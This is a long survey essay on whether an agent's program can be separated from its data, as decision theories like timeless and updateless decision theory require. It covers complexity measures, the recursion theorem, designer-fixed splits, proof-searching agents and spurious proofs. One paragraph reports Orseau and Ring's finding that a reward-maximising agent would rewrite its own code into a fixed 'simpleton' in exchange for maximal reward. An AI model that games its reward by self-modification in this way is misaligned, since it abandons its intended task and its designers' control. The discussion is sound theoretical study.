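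*Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) argues that many of these proposals are unsound and that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. The slides for their talk, *The problem of Sophistication*, explain the problem by comparing sophistication with Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a constant when we change the universal machine. A good measure of structure should have the same property.

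The simplest definitions of structure fail. Some count the bits that identify a model at the start of the shortest program for x on a universal machine. But a universal machine can encode models inefficiently. Bloem and colleagues describe one that identifies model number i by 2^i zeros, so model 10 needs 1,024 zeros and model 100 needs more than 10^30. This adds at most a constant number of bits to Kolmogorov complexity, because the machine can run a more efficient universal machine as its model. The measure of structure, however, is the same constant for every string if universal models are allowed, and depends heavily on how the machine numbers its models if they aren't.

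Measuring the model by K(f), as Vitányi does, removes that problem but leaves two others. Both arise because the definition accepts every pair whose total length is within some constant of K(x). Changing the universal machine can alter each total by up to a constant, which can move a model into or out of the accepted group. If the simplest accepted model is excluded, the next simplest may be far larger.

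*Underfitting* puts too much into the data. For example, the interpreter U can be given a time limit so generous that it affects only programs with extremely long running times. Bloem and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, to set the limit. The limited interpreter always stops, so it is total and Vitányi's restriction allows it, yet it still runs the shortest program for any ordinary string. They report that for some universal machines this interpreter is always the chosen model, so all the structure that interests us is counted as data.

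*Overfitting* puts too much into the model. For any string x, some model produces only x and needs no data. Bloem and colleagues report that for some universal machines, these models give shorter total descriptions than all others, by as large a constant as we like. The sophistication of every string then equals its full complexity.

For an agent, underfitting corresponds to treating an interpreter as its program, and overfitting to treating everything as its program. The universal machines in these arguments are contrived, and a defender of sophistication could reasonably ask us to use only natural ones. That might work in practice, since a programmer would never choose a machine that wastes 10^30 zeros, but the measure was supposed to separate program from data without relying on anyone's sense of what is natural. Bloem and colleagues also call their arguments for a general impossibility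 informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong, so their case is stronger against existing definitions of sophistication than against the idea itself.

Other difficulties remain even with a fixed universal machine. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that some strings' sophistication is unstable when the allowed slack changes by a constant, although a variant called coarse sophistication avoids this by adding the slack as a penalty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that strings of high sophistication exist, but no proof can show that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant. This follows from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which gives the same limit for Kolmogorov complexity.

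The constants are a particular problem for a small agent. A record of the toy agent's response to each whole-dollar offer from 0 to 99 would contain fifty refusals followed by fifty acceptances. One model of this record contains the pattern "refusals, then acceptances" and takes the number 50 as data, while another has 50 written into it. The number takes only about 7 bits, and the theory ignores differences of a constant size, so it cannot determine whether the reserve price belongs in the model or the data.

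A perfect measure might also put the line in the wrong place for decision theory. In an astronomical example, Vitányi puts the laws of gravity and the settings of the observations in the model, and only the measurement errors in the data. That makes sense for separating pattern from noise, but a decision theorist wants to separate what is fixed about an agent from what its choice may depend on, and a setting could belong on either side. *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012) discusses a similar mismatch. If our only data come from one three-legged horse, the best model of the data may well include three legs, although we think of a horse as having four. The paper defends this as the correct result for the data available, but also accepts that several models may compress the same data equally well.

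Grassberger goes further and argues that complexity depends on the observer's interests. He asks whether the shortest "program" for life on Earth should include the environmental fluctuations that led to the extinction of the dinosaurs. To an outside observer they are noise, but we wouldn't exist without them, so he thinks we have to count them as part of our program. On this view, there may be a good split between program and data for each purpose, but we can't find it by measurement alone without specifying the purpose.

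### Programs that refer to their own code

The decision theories described earlier need an agent that can reason about its own program. This can look impossible, since a program containing a full copy of itself would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that there is no such obstacle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, Kleene gave the theorem and its proof with little explanation in a 1938 paper that introduced a notation for ordinal numbers. It says that for any computable function g with two inputs, there is a program e such that

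```
f_e(y) = g(e, y)
```

In other words, we can write g as though it would be told the number of the program we are building, and a program exists for which that number is correct. The proof uses specialisation twice over. Since g and s are computable, there is a program m that computes

```
f_m(x, y) = g( s(x, x), y )
```

Now let e = s(m, m), which is program m with its own number written in as its first input. Then

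```
f_e(y) = f_m(m, y) = g( s(m, m), y ) = g(e, y)
```

In the expression f_m(m, y), the same m is both the program and part of its data. The finished program stores m rather than a complete copy of itself, and can compute its own number as s(m, m) when needed. The theorem gives Dai's algorithm a way to recognise calls to its own source code in the universes it considers. Programs that compare an opponent's source text with their own can use the same construction.

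The recursion theorem works with any split between program and data that we choose, so a program's ability to find its own code doesn't determine which program it is. Suppose we want the toy agent to report the number of its own program along with its decision. We can build this agent in two ways.

1. We apply the recursion theorem to the general rule, with the reserve price still an input. This gives a program e that reports e. We then write in 50, which produces the program s(e, 50).
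2. We write in 50 first and apply the recursion theorem afterwards. This gives a program c that reports c.

Both agents accept an offer of 60 and refuse an offer of 40. The first reports e, the number of the general rule inside it, even though its complete listing is s(e, 50). The second reports c, the number of its complete listing. The twin with a reserve price of 45 reports the same number as the toy agent if we build it by the first method, and a different number if we build it by the second. Neither method involves a mistake, so what an agent reports as its own program depends on which method its builder chose.

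### What fixing an interface settles

If we stipulate that the toy agent's only input is the offer and its only output is "accept" or "refuse", the differences between its three splits don't affect what a decision theorist can evaluate. The agent computes the same function from offers to actions whether the reserve price is in a variable, in the comparison instruction or in a text that an interpreter reads. This answers much of the 2009 remark about universal machines, since running the agent through an interpreter doesn't add to its inputs unless we also let the interpreted program vary.

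A different interface gives a different set of policies. With offers of 40 and 60 as the only inputs, the agent has the four policies listed earlier. If the reserve price, either 45 or 50, is also an input, there are four possible inputs and sixteen policies. The theory of computation allows either interface, because specialisation turns a program for the larger one into a program for the smaller one.

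We also can't discover the right interface by examining the device more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that a definition becomes a specification when someone uses it to judge whether a device is correct. It quotes the computer scientist Raymond Turner, who contrasts specifications with scientific theories. When observations disagree with a theory, we change the theory, but when a computer doesn't meet its specification, the buyer expects a different computer. An interface is part of a specification in this sense. Wires and memory limit what the interface can be, since an agent can't respond to a signal that never reaches it. But they don't determine whether a stored number such as the reserve price is a setting the agent receives or part of the agent.

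## The view that the designer fixes the split

The theory of computation leaves the interface open, so someone has to choose it, and for an artificial agent the obvious candidate is its designer. One commenter in the 2009 discussion of Hanson's post defended timeless and updateless decision theory by arguing that they are for agents that we design. The commenter reasoned that we will almost certainly have divided such an agent into program and data while designing it, so it can take that division as given when it starts using the theory.

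Another commenter added that an agent which started with a different split would have been a different agent, so it is not surprising if it decides differently. An agent that reasons about its own program needs some representation of that program, such as a list of its possible inputs or a node that stands for its own output, and the designer has to write this into the source code. If two designers choose different splits, and the difference affects what their agents do, then the agents' source code differs too. An observer could split the same source code in many other ways, but the agent's own calculation uses only the split its designer wrote into it.

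A third commenter agreed that Hanson had found a real problem, but asked what was wrong with treating the split as an external input until someone solves it. Evidential decision theory already needs a utility function and a prior (the probabilities an agent starts with), and causal decision theory also needs a set of causal relationships. People use both theories even though neither specifies where to get these inputs. On this view, Hanson's conclusion is true but fairly harmless, since evidential decision theory also yields no recommendations without a prior.

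Others in the discussion argued that causal decision theory also needs a boundary around the agent. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could identify with both players and choose among the four pairs of moves, yet nobody does this or blames the theory for allowing it. The comparison is limited because a causal graph of the game shows that one player can't physically make the other's move, while no similar fact shows whether the toy agent's reserve price belongs to its program.

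### What a designer has to supply

McAllister lists what anyone must specify to define an updateless algorithm. If we rebuild the toy agent as an updateless agent that sells an item for its owner, the list might look like this.

| What the designer supplies | For an updateless seller |
|---|---|
| Set of inputs | an offer of 40, an offer of 60 |
| Set of outputs | accept, refuse |
| World programs and their possible histories | a market in which a buyer makes one offer, with histories such as "offered 60, accepted" |
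| Utility function over histories | the owner's money at the end, counting an unsold item as 50 |
| Mathematical intuition | the probability of each history, given what the agent returns |
| Set of input-output mappings (version 1.1 only) | the four policies |

The offer is data because the designer put it in the set of inputs. Since the value of 50 appears only in the utility function, it is part of the program, which no row of the table contains. McAllister's definitions allow any set of inputs, so a designer can make the reserve price an input. The histories listed also depend on the designer's beliefs, because they are the ones that the world programs might produce as far as the algorithm or its writers know.

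In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave designers a reason to draw a line in a particular place. They divide an agent into an architecture M, which is a fixed interpreter, and a program l that the architecture runs. At each time step the architecture takes the program, the agent's internal state and its latest percept (what it senses at that moment), then updates the state and produces an action:

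```
M :  program × internal state × percept   →   new internal state × action
```

The architecture is whatever the designer has to work with, and the program is what the designer gets to choose. The best program is best only relative to an architecture:

```
best program for M  =  the l that maximises   Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E),   among programs M can run
```

Here E is an environment the agent might face, p(E) is its probability, and V is the utility of the resulting history. The utility function defines the problem the designer is solving, and the agent need not contain a copy of it.

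Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts mail before a deadline. In one of their examples, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a 6-second deadline, that is the 5-second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds and become the best choice.

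This is a sensible way to divide an agent, but it avoids Hanson's problem instead of solving it. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment changes only in response to the agent's actions. Two programs that produce the same actions from the same percepts therefore have the same value, wherever they store their settings. Such environments contain no predictor who has read the agent's program, and no twin whose move changes when the designer considers a different program. Those are the cases in which applying the theories described earlier requires specifying what the agent's program is.

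### Choosing a split is itself a decision

If the designer chooses the split, we can ask how they should choose it. Suppose a designer builds two machines to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and the machines differ only in their serial numbers. If the designer treats the serial number as data, the machines share a program and cooperate. If the designer treats it as part of the program, the machines are like Hanson's players that differ by one atom, and they defect. The designer should therefore treat the serial number as data. They can work this out by ordinary causal reasoning, without dividing themselves into program and data, because installing the code causes both machines to cooperate.

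Suppose each machine has its own designer, and neither machine can inspect the other. Building a machine that cooperates no longer makes the other machine cooperate. Each designer gets 1 more by building a machine that defects, whatever the other designer builds, so the designers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves. They might cooperate because they reason alike, but then each has to decide what counts as the program they share, which is Hanson's question applied to the designers. The designer argument works when one designer controls all the copies, or when a predictor examines the finished agent, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question in a case like this one.

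Even a designer who can rely on causal reasoning has to know what situations the agent will face. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build the agent that will gain the most utility over its lifetime. He argues that functional decision theory isn't guaranteed to be the right choice, since someone might punish the agents that use it. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent also cooperates with its twin, because it counts the twin's losses as its own.

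In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but box B contains the million only if the predictor thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so with a perfect predictor, an agent that one-boxes in the original gets $1,000 in the Revenge, and an agent that two-boxes in the original gets $1,001,000. If an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, a designer should build a one-boxer only if the chance of the original is above about 50.03%. A commenter replied to Schwarz that people reward trustworthiness all the time and that predictors like the one in the Revenge are rare. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and a designer would need to know similar facts to choose between splits.

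Some critics think the engineer's problem of how to program an AI falls outside decision theory. One of them, in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, holds that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible. A reply on the same page accuses the critic of settling the dispute by definition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* separates the two questions in its title, and quotes a writer who switched from asking which decision gives the best results to asking which decision theory does.

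In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) treats this as a disagreement about what to test. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher, who varies one thing and observes the effect. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, but theories that recommend one-boxing do better if we vary the agent's theory and let the predictor respond. Greene thinks the second experiment explains why people who work on AI often favour one-boxing. The designer argument fits the second experiment because designers install theories and don't choose individual acts. Someone who thinks rationality is about acts can accept everything the designer says about the split and still deny that the resulting agent chooses rationally.

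### Disposition-based decision theory and the initial snapshot

A designer finishes an agent at a particular time, so one could count whatever the agent contains then as program and whatever reaches it afterwards as data. The philosopher Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* makes a similar division, although he wasn't writing about source code. Fisher revises an earlier theory by the philosopher David Gauthier. As Greene quotes him, Gauthier calls a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect their choices to yield at least as much utility as they would with any other disposition. Fisher defends his version by arguing that it serves the purposes for which people commonly use the notion of rationality better than causal decision theory does.

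To apply the theory, we need to know when to suppose that the agent's dispositions were different. Fisher calls this time the *critical point* and defines it as the most recent time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for the agent's dispositions to form in the normal way. In Newcomb's problem it must come before the predictor fills the boxes, and in short scenarios generally it comes before the first event in the usual description. A disposition to take only box B, held from that time on, causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so Fisher's agent takes only box B.

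One commenter in the 2009 discussion remarked that the exact time of the snapshot doesn't matter as long as it is early enough, which for Newcomb's problem means before the prediction. But two snapshots that are both early enough can split the agent differently. Suppose the toy agent's owner sets its threshold to 50 on Monday, a buyer's predictor scans the agent on Tuesday, and the buyer makes an offer on Wednesday. A snapshot taken between the setting and the scan includes the threshold as part of the agent, while a snapshot from Sunday makes it something the agent received later. Fisher's definition favours the later snapshot if setting the threshold is a natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions, which it probably is.

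Yudkowsky, following a point by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, objected that the predictor might have worked from a record of the universe made a billion years ago. The critical point would then come after the prediction, and an agent that compares dispositions by their causal effects would take both boxes. A defender of Fisher's theory answered that we could move the critical point back before the record and treat the early universe as having dispositions that led to the agent's own. This preserves the one-box answer, but no agent exists at that date, so the whole agent has become data. The defender thought such cases had little practical significance. Another commenter complained that Fisher offers only informal guidance for locating the critical point. The definition does seem to depend heavily on the words "natural" and "normal". These are easier to apply to a designed agent, because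 the time when the designer finishes the code is a natural choice for the critical point.

### People, and agents that rewrite themselves

People have no such date. The commenter who proposed the designer argument applied it to us to the extent that we design ourselves. For instance, someone who resolves never to pay blackmailers has fixed a small part of their own program. Another commenter suggested that we already divide at least some part of ourselves into program and data, and that this part can use the theory to decide how to divide the rest and even to reconsider the original division. Whether an agent would endorse its own split is a separate question.

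Other commenters found no pre-existing division. One said that the boundary depends on the purpose. Another tried to set outer limits. Behaviour that a crash-test dummy in your place would share, such as accelerating downwards after a push off a cliff, doesn't come from your program, but writing down a plan and then carrying it out does. These limits seem right, but they exclude very little. Memories, habits and moods all lie between them, and two people who reason alike will usually differ in all three.

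A defender can consistently limit the theories to artificial agents, but functional decision theory would then not cover some of its standard examples, such as people deciding whether to smoke or to pay blackmail.

Artificial agents don't always keep the split between program and data that their designers gave them. Learning alone poses little difficulty for the view that the designer fixes the split. If the toy agent lowers its threshold by 1 after each day without a sale, Russell and Subramanian would put the threshold in its internal state and the rule for lowering it in the program, which never changes. The designer has moved the threshold from program to data, but the split is still definite.

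It is harder to say what stays fixed when an agent can replace its own code. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analysed such agents in 2011. In their model, a fixed framework runs the agent's current code on the history of its interactions, and the code returns an action and the code to run next. They consider an agent that is offered maximum reward forever if it turns itself into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, and conclude that an agent built to maximise reward would accept.

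Suppose two of these agents begin with identical code and later rewrite themselves differently. If the program is the initial code, they are still two instances of one program with different histories. If it is the current code, they are running different programs. The first answer suits the decision about whether to rewrite, since both agents faced it with the same code. It suits later decisions less well, because by then the agents may reason in completely different ways. A designer could specify in advance which answer each agent should use, but would have to put that specification in code the agent can't change.

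In 2012 Orseau and Ring removed the fixed framework too. They wanted to go beyond Russell's account, which keeps the agent's machinery separate from the world it acts in. In their later model, the environment computes the agent and can alter it, and the designer chooses only an initial program of limited length. Only the rules of the environment that runs the agent are guaranteed to stay fixed. If the program must be whatever can't change, then the program is the laws of physics, which is Hanson's extreme.

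### Whether a split is like a prior

Much of the appeal of treating the split as an external input comes from comparing it to a prior. Bayesians disagree about how much freedom agents should have in choosing priors. *Impermissive Bayesianism* distinguishes impermissive accounts, which imply that for any body of evidence there is a single state of belief that everyone with that evidence should have, from permissive accounts, which do not. A permissive Bayesian could likewise allow two agents whose source code matches, except for the part that records the split, to use different splits without either making a mistake. Hanson's objection has less force against someone who never expected a single correct split.

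In the 2009 discussion, one commenter distrusted this move even for priors, calling a prior a "get out of jail card". The commenter argued that a Bayesian could answer every question in game theory by telling players to do whatever is best given their prior over their opponents' actions. Anyone satisfied with that answer would never have discovered Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is best against the others'. The reply was that we can use Bayesian methods before we know where priors should come from. Both points seem fair and could apply to splits.

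Priors have another defence, which is that their influence often fades. Suppose two agents watch the same coin, whose bias neither knows. One starts with every bias equally likely, and the other starts as if it had already seen nine heads. They initially give the next toss a probability of heads of 0.50 and 0.91. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the probabilities are 0.600 and 0.603. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Then both agents are certain that, as the number n of shared observations grows,

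```
the largest difference, over all events A, between  P(A | x1,...,xn)  and  Q(A | x1,...,xn)   →   0
```

The theorem gives no time limit, and it doesn't apply if one agent rules out something the other considers possible. Still, it means that an arbitrary choice of prior need not permanently affect what updating agents believe.

An updateless agent has something comparable in ordinary problems. If what happens after an input depends only on the agent's output for that input, the value of a policy f is a sum with one term for each input:

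```
EU(f)  =  Σ P(x) · E( U | x, f(x) )
```

The agent can then maximise each term separately. The prior probability P(x) scales the value of every output for input x equally, so it doesn't affect which output is best, and the agent acts as an updating agent would. Two updateless agents with different priors will therefore tend to act alike after a long shared history, except where their outputs are nearly tied in value.

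This breaks down when an output for one input affects what happens after another, because the policy's value no longer separates into independent terms. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent with a prior of 0.5 on heads pays and one with a prior of 0.995 refuses, even though both have seen the coin land heads. Further evidence about the coin cannot remove the difference, because neither agent conditions on it when comparing policies, so in these problems an updateless agent permanently depends on its designer's prior.

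The problem is worse for splits, because merging fails even if the agent updates. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its reserve price belongs to its program or its data, and observes its own behaviour to find out. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, as they did for the toy agent and its twin, so by Bayes' rule no observation changes the agent's relative confidence in them. A causal graph is easier to test, because an experimenter can intervene on one variable and see whether another responds. An agent can still learn that one split earns more than another, but it then needs a reason to treat higher earnings as evidence that the split is correct.

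A defender could instead compare the split to the utility function, which the commenter also counted as an external input. Nobody expects evidence to make agents with different utility functions agree, or thinks expected utility is useless because they disagree. But a utility function represents what an agent or its owner wants. The owner of the toy agent wants money, and has no reason to care where the reserve price is in the source code unless moving it changes how much the agent makes.

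## The view that sound logical inference makes the split irrelevant

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson in 2009 that an agent doesn't have to choose a split. If it reasons soundly, it can describe itself in several ways at once, and the descriptions will never lead it to conflicting conclusions.

His example is a pocket calculator. Suppose we know its transistor diagram but don't know what 3 + 3 is. We type in 3 + 3 and the calculator shows 6. We can take this to mean that 3 + 3 = 6, that 3 + 3 is an even number, that 2 × 3 = 6, or that a circuit with this diagram shows 6 when someone presses those keys. At first, we may learn something different about a second calculator from each description. The fact about the circuit applies to any calculator with the same diagram, while the fact about addition applies to any calculator that adds correctly. But the conclusions should be compatible. If we derived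 contradictory predictions for the second calculator from two descriptions, we would have made a mistake in our reasoning, and choosing one description as correct wouldn't fix it.

We can reason the same way about the toy agent and its twin with a threshold of 45. Suppose we know both agents' code and that they received the same offer, but we don't know the amount. If the toy agent accepted, the offer was at least 50, so the twin accepted too. If the toy agent refused, the offer was below 50, and the twin may have accepted or refused. We reach these conclusions whether we call the agents two programs or one program with two settings.

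### One mathematical fact instead of a class of programs

In his summary of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky used a formula that refers to itself:

```
choose the a that maximises   Σ u(o) · P( this computation returns a  □→  o  |  rest of the universe )
```

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". "This computation" refers to the formula itself, not the agent's whole brain. The agent doesn't yet know which action maximises the formula, though the answer is a single mathematical fact. It supposes one answer, then uses everything it knows about logic and the world to work out what else would be true. Yudkowsky compares this to mathematicians knowing that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true.

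On this account, the advice to treat all similar computations as having the same output is only a rough summary. The agent never has to define which programs count as similar to its own, because it infers each link separately. Another participant asked whether the utilities and probabilities were inputs to "this computation". Yudkowsky answered that one could see them that way, but that doing so shouldn't affect any conclusion.

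He also answered Hanson's extreme case, in which the laws of physics are the program. The agent can't infer anything about the laws of physics by supposing that it returns a particular output, unless it already knows that some output is incompatible with them. If the agent does know this, it also knows that it won't return that output, so it can stop considering it.

One commenter agreed that Hanson's question would need no answer if we had a general theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what we know. But the commenter argued that, without such a theory, a Prisoner's Dilemma player whose opponent is similar but not identical still needs to know whether it controls both moves. Yudkowsky replied that a bystander who learned one player's move would have just as much trouble inferring the other's. He concluded that the difficulty was with logical inference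 in general, not with his theory in particular. He also called his theory "very much a partial solution", because it assumes a "magic module" for reasoning about impossible worlds.

The comparison with a bystander leaves out a difference that Yudkowsky himself raised and credited to Drescher. A bystander learns the output that a mechanism really returned, and facts can't contradict each other. An agent making a decision supposes several outputs, and all but one of these suppositions are false. A bystander who sees a copy of the agent's mechanism choose action 2 can infer that action 2 had the higher expected utility. The agent must not infer this when it only supposes that it chooses action 2, or every option would look best as soon as the agent considered it.

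Yudkowsky suggested two ways to prevent this. The agent could keep deductions about other physical mechanisms separate from deductions about its own calculation. Or it could arrange logical facts in something like a causal order, so that it could suppose a different output without changing the utility comparison that produces the output. Both were only sketches, so his reply to Hanson depended on a kind of reasoning that nobody had yet specified.

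### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, made part of this reasoning exact. The world is a program, `world()`, that takes no input and returns a utility. It calls another program, `agent()`, which returns a number standing for an action. The agent has the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes:

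```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent then does the following.

1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. It finds the statement with the largest u among those it has proved.
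3. It returns the a in that statement.

Two proofs are easy to find and don't require looking inside the agent's code. One shows that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000, and the other that agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000. So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

"Implies" has its ordinary logical meaning here, so an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Since the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent's method works because it can't prove the second implication. If it could prove both, it could prove that it doesn't return 2, and therefore that returning 2 implies any utility at all, including one far above a million. It would then return 2, and its formal system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system is consistent and the search is long enough to find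 the relevant proofs, so the agent can consider returning 2 without discovering that the supposition is impossible.

In Nesov (2010), *Controlling Constant Programs*, the prediction comes from a different program:

```
def world2():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent knows that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`, but the two programs need not resemble each other in any other way. The proof needs only one more line:

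```
suppose    agent() = 2
known      agent2() = agent()
so         agent2() = 2, and box B is empty
so         world2() = 0 + 1,000 = 1,000
```

By a similar proof, returning 1 yields 1,000,000, so the agent again takes only box B. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested a simpler agent that replaces the calls to `agent()` with a fixed number, runs the world program, and picks the number with the highest payoff. That agent succeeds in `world()` but fails in `world2()`, because `agent2()` keeps returning the real decision whatever number we substitute for `agent()`. Taking both boxes then looks worth $1,000 more, as it does to a causal agent.

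Nesov concludes that a problem shouldn't specify in advance where the agent's decision enters the world. Even if we replace the remaining call with a third equivalent program, so that `agent()` appears nowhere in the world's code, the agent can still prove how the utility depends on its decision. He calls this *ambient control*, because the agent may affect the world from anywhere, and part of its task is to work out how.

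Soares and Fallenstein explain why sound logical inference removes the need to locate the agent's program in the world. A graph-based version of updateless decision theory works only if someone has recognised every copy of the agent's algorithm. Their proof-based version needs only descriptions of the environment, E(), and the agent, A(). It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome o, tries each policy π. It returns the first π for which it can prove "A() = π implies E() = o" in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of whole numbers. Finding such a proof includes identifying the relevant copies.

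They apply the algorithm to a case in which a blackmailer has stolen the agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but will release it only after predicting that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. Paying can't lead to 0, since the blackmailer would predict it and release the virus. If the agent refuses, the instance of it that the blackmailer reasons about also refuses, so the blackmailer doesn't release the virus and the outcome is 0. The algorithm therefore returns "refuse" without anyone having to tell it that the blackmailer's prediction contains a copy of the agent.

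Yudkowsky's claim about the calculator is now exact enough to check against the toy agent's three splits, which provably give the same action on every offer. A few extra lines can turn any proof that begins by supposing that the specialised rule refuses an offer of 60 into a proof about the interpreter. So the split doesn't matter for a supposition about a single output, provided the agent can find those extra lines.

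The search still needs a list of policies, and that list depends on the interface. If both the offer and the reserve price are inputs, each policy also specifies what the program returns when the reserve price is 45. Supposing such a policy therefore has consequences for the twin that may not follow from supposing a policy for offers alone. The agent can use sound inference to work out the consequences of either supposition, but that doesn't determine which one it should make.

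### Spurious proofs

Yudkowsky's reply required only that the agent's logic be sound. A choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows that soundness isn't enough. In the version from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the world returns 5 if the agent returns 5, and 10 if it returns 10. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to utility x and taking the $10 leads to utility y, with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

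An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5 because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, and returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
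3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is called a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would be worth nothing, which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking can't correct the error, because every step of the proof is valid and the statement it proves is true.

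Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap because it collects every proof within its limit before choosing. In the five-and-ten problem, it would also find the easy proof that taking the $10 is worth 10. Together with P, this would prove that it doesn't take the $10, leading to the contradiction described earlier. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which Slepnev posted as cousin_it, shows that valid reasoning alone gives little protection. Its agent acts on a proof from another program after checking that the proof is valid. By an argument from Löb's theorem, the other program can supply a valid proof that makes the agent take 5 instead of 10.

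This can also happen by accident. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the 10, the natural proof that 10 is better becomes longer, while the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't need the calculation. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

Probabilities don't remove the problem either. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post imagined a world that gives a utility of 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A badly chosen probability function might assign 99% probability to the statement that action 1 implies a utility of 1, and the same to the statement that action 2 implies a utility of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so we can't detect the fault by checking how much probability the function assigns to false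 statements.

The best-known repair is to have the agent "play chicken" with its own formal system by immediately taking any action it proves it won't take. A consistent system can therefore never prove that an action is impossible, so the agent can't reject the $10 for the reason above. Later versions in provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about provability, don't need this rule.

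The search order of Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm protects it in a similar way. If it could prove that it doesn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would choose it after all. They credit Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) with showing that the algorithm reliably finds the best policy among those with provable outcomes. The protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a very simple program always returns Low. The algorithm can prove that this program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove that returning Med would yield 3, and may recommend Med over High. Slepnev likewise says that his method explains only suppositions about an agent's own actions and would fail badly for another agent's. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison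 with a bystander, since the method that makes suppositions manageable works only for an agent reasoning about itself.

Even without a misleading search, a proof may not give the consequence we want. Garrabrant informally conjectured a connection between the genuine logical consequences of a supposition and the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

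Almost every mathematician thinks Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would presumably pay 10. But suppose, within Peano arithmetic, that the agent takes action 1. Then there is a proof that action 1 pays 10, and running the agent's code gives a proof that it takes action 1. Together these prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic must be inconsistent and the payment must be 0. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that action 1 implies a payment of 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though it doesn't seem that action 1 would really pay 0.

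### Unproved links and approximate agents

The calculation for `world2()` relied on the agent knowing that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`. By Rice's theorem, no general method can recognise all such equivalences. If the agent can't prove this one, it can show only that returning 1 pays either 0 or 1,000,000, and that returning 2 pays either 1,000 or 1,001,000. It can't prove any statement of the form it needs, so Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm returns whichever policy comes first on its list. They expect the same failure in worlds that involve chance, and in worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

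Yudkowsky accepted in 2009 that an agent might fail to notice things similar to itself. He said that all of them would then do worse, but that a sound agent still wouldn't reach a contradiction. This result is weaker than it first appears, because what the agent does then depends on which links it can prove. Another commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that, with limited resources, we may be able to prove different things about two programs that always return the same result. For example, the toy agent's specialised rule and its interpreter version are equivalent, but a proof about the interpreter takes more steps, so an agent with a strict limit might find one proof and miss the other. How the code is written can therefore still affect such an agent's decision.

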